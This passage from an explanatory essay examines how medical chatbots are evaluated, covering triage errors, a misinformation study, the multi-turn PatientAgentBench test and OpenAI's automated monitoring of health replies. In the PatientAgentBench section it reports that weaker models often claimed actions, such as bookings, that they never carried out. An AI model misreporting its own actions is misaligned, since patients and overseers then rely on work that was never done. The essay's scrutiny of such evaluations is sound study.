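One comparison in their results makes ChatGPT Health look worse. With the original prompt, the six models sent the asthma patient whose case included measurements to the emergency department in all 12 attempts. The released figures imply that ChatGPT Health failed to do so in 13 of 16 versions. Some of those versions contained distractions that the six models never saw, but ChatGPT Health also chose the less urgent level on the basic version. The exam-style prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the six other models handled it correctly. The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of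 how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, but its handling of this asthma case is still a real concern.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tests newer chatbots on more respiratory cases. Among 50 high-risk answers from each, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. With so few answers, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 19%. None of these triage tests measures harm, since no patient stayed at home because of the advice. But they can identify cases in which following the advice would probably harm someone, and developers have good reason to fix those cases.

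### Five chatbots and questions about misinformation

Other tests check for false or misleading content rather than wrong urgency. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 questions each and had two experts rate the answers. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that 49.6% of the answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

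The study appeared in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, but the team had questioned the chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) in February 2025. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* names these products but not their model versions, which makes the results hard to compare with any other test. ChatGPT was not yet running on GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

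The team wrote questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance that were meant to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and acknowledges that this may have overstated how common bad answers are. The one-fifth figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of everyday health answers that are dangerous. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have found better answers through a search engine.

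Of the 49 answers that make up the 19.6%, 40 were responses to open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, and nine were responses to questions with a fixed set of answers. Again, a test with answer options would have made the chatbots look safer than they were when writing freely. The chatbots also seldom expressed doubt, and none gave a fully accurate list of references.

BMJ Group attributes 29 highly problematic answers to Grok alone, which would be more than half of the total of 49. But in the same statement it says that the quality of the answers did not differ significantly among the five chatbots, so the 29 may also include the somewhat problematic answers.

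### Grading a whole conversation

Amazon's health AI team released *PatientAgentBench* in July 2026. Unlike HealthBench, it lets the conversation develop. The model under test acts as an assistant for a primary care practice and can book appointments, request prescriptions or put the patient in a queue for a video call. Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on the same 1,200 scenarios.

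| | HealthBench | PatientAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| What the grader judges | The final reply | The whole conversation, of up to 15 turns |
| Who writes the user's messages | They are fixed in advance | A language model playing a patient |
| Criteria | Mostly written for one conversation | The same 102 for every conversation |
| Actions the model can take | None | 15 tools, such as booking a visit |
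| Score | Percentage of rubric points | 1 to 5 on each of six dimensions |

The assistant sees the patient's record but has to ask for the reason for the visit. A panel of language models then grades the transcript using the full details of the case, including which actions the assistant actually carried out. If the son asks for a dental appointment for his mother, an assistant that books one for next Thursday has done exactly what he asked, but she may lose an eye as a result. HealthBench can penalise a reply that lacks emergency advice, but it cannot detect when an assistant gives good advice and then books the wrong appointment, or claims a booking it never made.

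The weakest models often reported actions they had not carried out. Pass rates varied most on triage, from 32% for the weakest model to 88% for the strongest. Many models carried out an administrative request without first asking about symptoms. The leading models failed on clinical safety in only 1% to 3% of cases, for instance by leaving out crisis resources in an emergency.

There is other evidence that testing single replies overstates how well models perform. In *THREADMED-QA*, the test that used patients' follow-up messages from Reddit, the share of wrong answers roughly tripled between the first message and the third. Munnangi and Savage also found that after one wrong answer, another was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely, depending on the model. Some of this must be because some conversations are difficult throughout. But a model may also build on its own earlier mistake, which HealthBench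 cannot detect because the tested model did not write the earlier replies.

The flexibility of *PatientAgentBench* makes its conversations harder to grade. Its criteria have to fit every conversation, so the panel of models must infer from the case that this particular mother needs someone to ask about her eyes. Clinicians and the panel reached 79% to 93% "adjacent agreement", a measure that normally counts two scores as agreeing if they are at most one point apart. On a five-point scale, two graders who picked scores at random would reach 52% adjacent agreement (13 of the 25 possible pairs). The agreement is better than chance, but the panel could still be a point too generous on nearly every conversation.

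The simulated patient is the larger difficulty, because it is told to begin with its most pressing concern and not to leave too early, and just over half of the patients have a cooperative personality. The son, in contrast, began by mentioning ibuprofen and might leave after one reply. Clinicians still rated the conversations 4.78 out of 5 for realism on average, with an occasional complaint about phrases such as "crisis level symptoms". Simulated users did much better than real ones in the British trial, so the strongest model's pass rate of 88% is probably best treated as an upper estimate of how well it would handle the same cases with people. A low pass rate is more informative, because a model that fails to question a cooperative patient is unlikely to do better with a difficult one.

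### OpenAI's monitoring of live traffic

Unlike any of these researchers, OpenAI has the conversations of hundreds of millions of people who really wanted the answer. In June 2026 it reported that the share of ChatGPT's health replies with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. Automated monitors flag the problems so that no employee has to read private chats. GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May during that period, is the most likely cause of any real improvement.

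The announcement does not give the starting rate. A 71% fall would mean 71,000 fewer flagged replies per million if the starting rate were 10%, but 710 fewer if it were 0.1%.

It also doesn't report how often the monitors are wrong, which could change the result even if they run exactly as before. Suppose 10% of the old model's replies contained an error and the monitors caught 80% of those, flagging 8% of all replies. If the new model makes errors in 5% of its replies, but they are subtler and the monitors catch only 46% of them, the monitors will flag 2.3% of all replies. Flags would then have fallen by 71%, but errors only by half. The true fall in errors could equally be larger than 71%, if the monitors raise many false alarms and the number of those hasn't changed.

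Outsiders can't settle this because they don't have access to the conversations or the monitors. OpenAI has good reasons to keep the conversations private, but it could still publish the two rates and have physicians check a sample of flagged and unflagged replies from users who consent, or let an outside auditor do so. Even then, the figure would cover only false statements. A reply that gave the son accurate information about ibuprofen but never mentioned his mother's eyesight would pass. The monitors also don't record whether she went to a doctor.

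### Whether rubric scores predict users' decisions

No published study seems to have tested whether people make better decisions with a chatbot that scores higher on HealthBench or a similar rubric. The British trial compared its results with exam scores and simulated patients, but it first appeared in April 2025, a month before HealthBench. It also tested only three models, too few to estimate how rubric scores relate to users' decisions. GPT-4o later scored poorly on HealthBench, so its users' poor results in the trial do not contradict the rubric.

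One reason to expect a link is that HealthBench rewards models for asking about missing facts, which account for part of what went wrong in the trial. One reason to doubt it is that HealthBench also rewards completeness, and a more complete reply gives the reader more possibilities to sort through. Participants were already failing to pick out the relevant condition when the chatbot had named it. A model could gain points by listing three more causes of headache and leave the son less sure what to do.

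A simple first step would be to write rubrics for the ten scenarios in the trial and grade the replies participants received. If the rubrics measure something useful, people who got higher-scoring replies should have made better choices. This comparison would be confounded, though, because people who describe symptoms clearly will tend to get better replies and may also make better decisions whatever reply they get.

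A new trial could avoid this by randomly assigning people to a control group or to models with widely different rubric scores. If 44% of users choose the right level of care with the weaker model, researchers would need about 390 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 54%, and about 1,560 to detect a rise to 49%. Ideally, two of the models would differ only in whether the developer had trained them on rubrics. If the trained model scored ten points higher but its users chose no better, the developer would know that the extra points reflected changes its users couldn't use.
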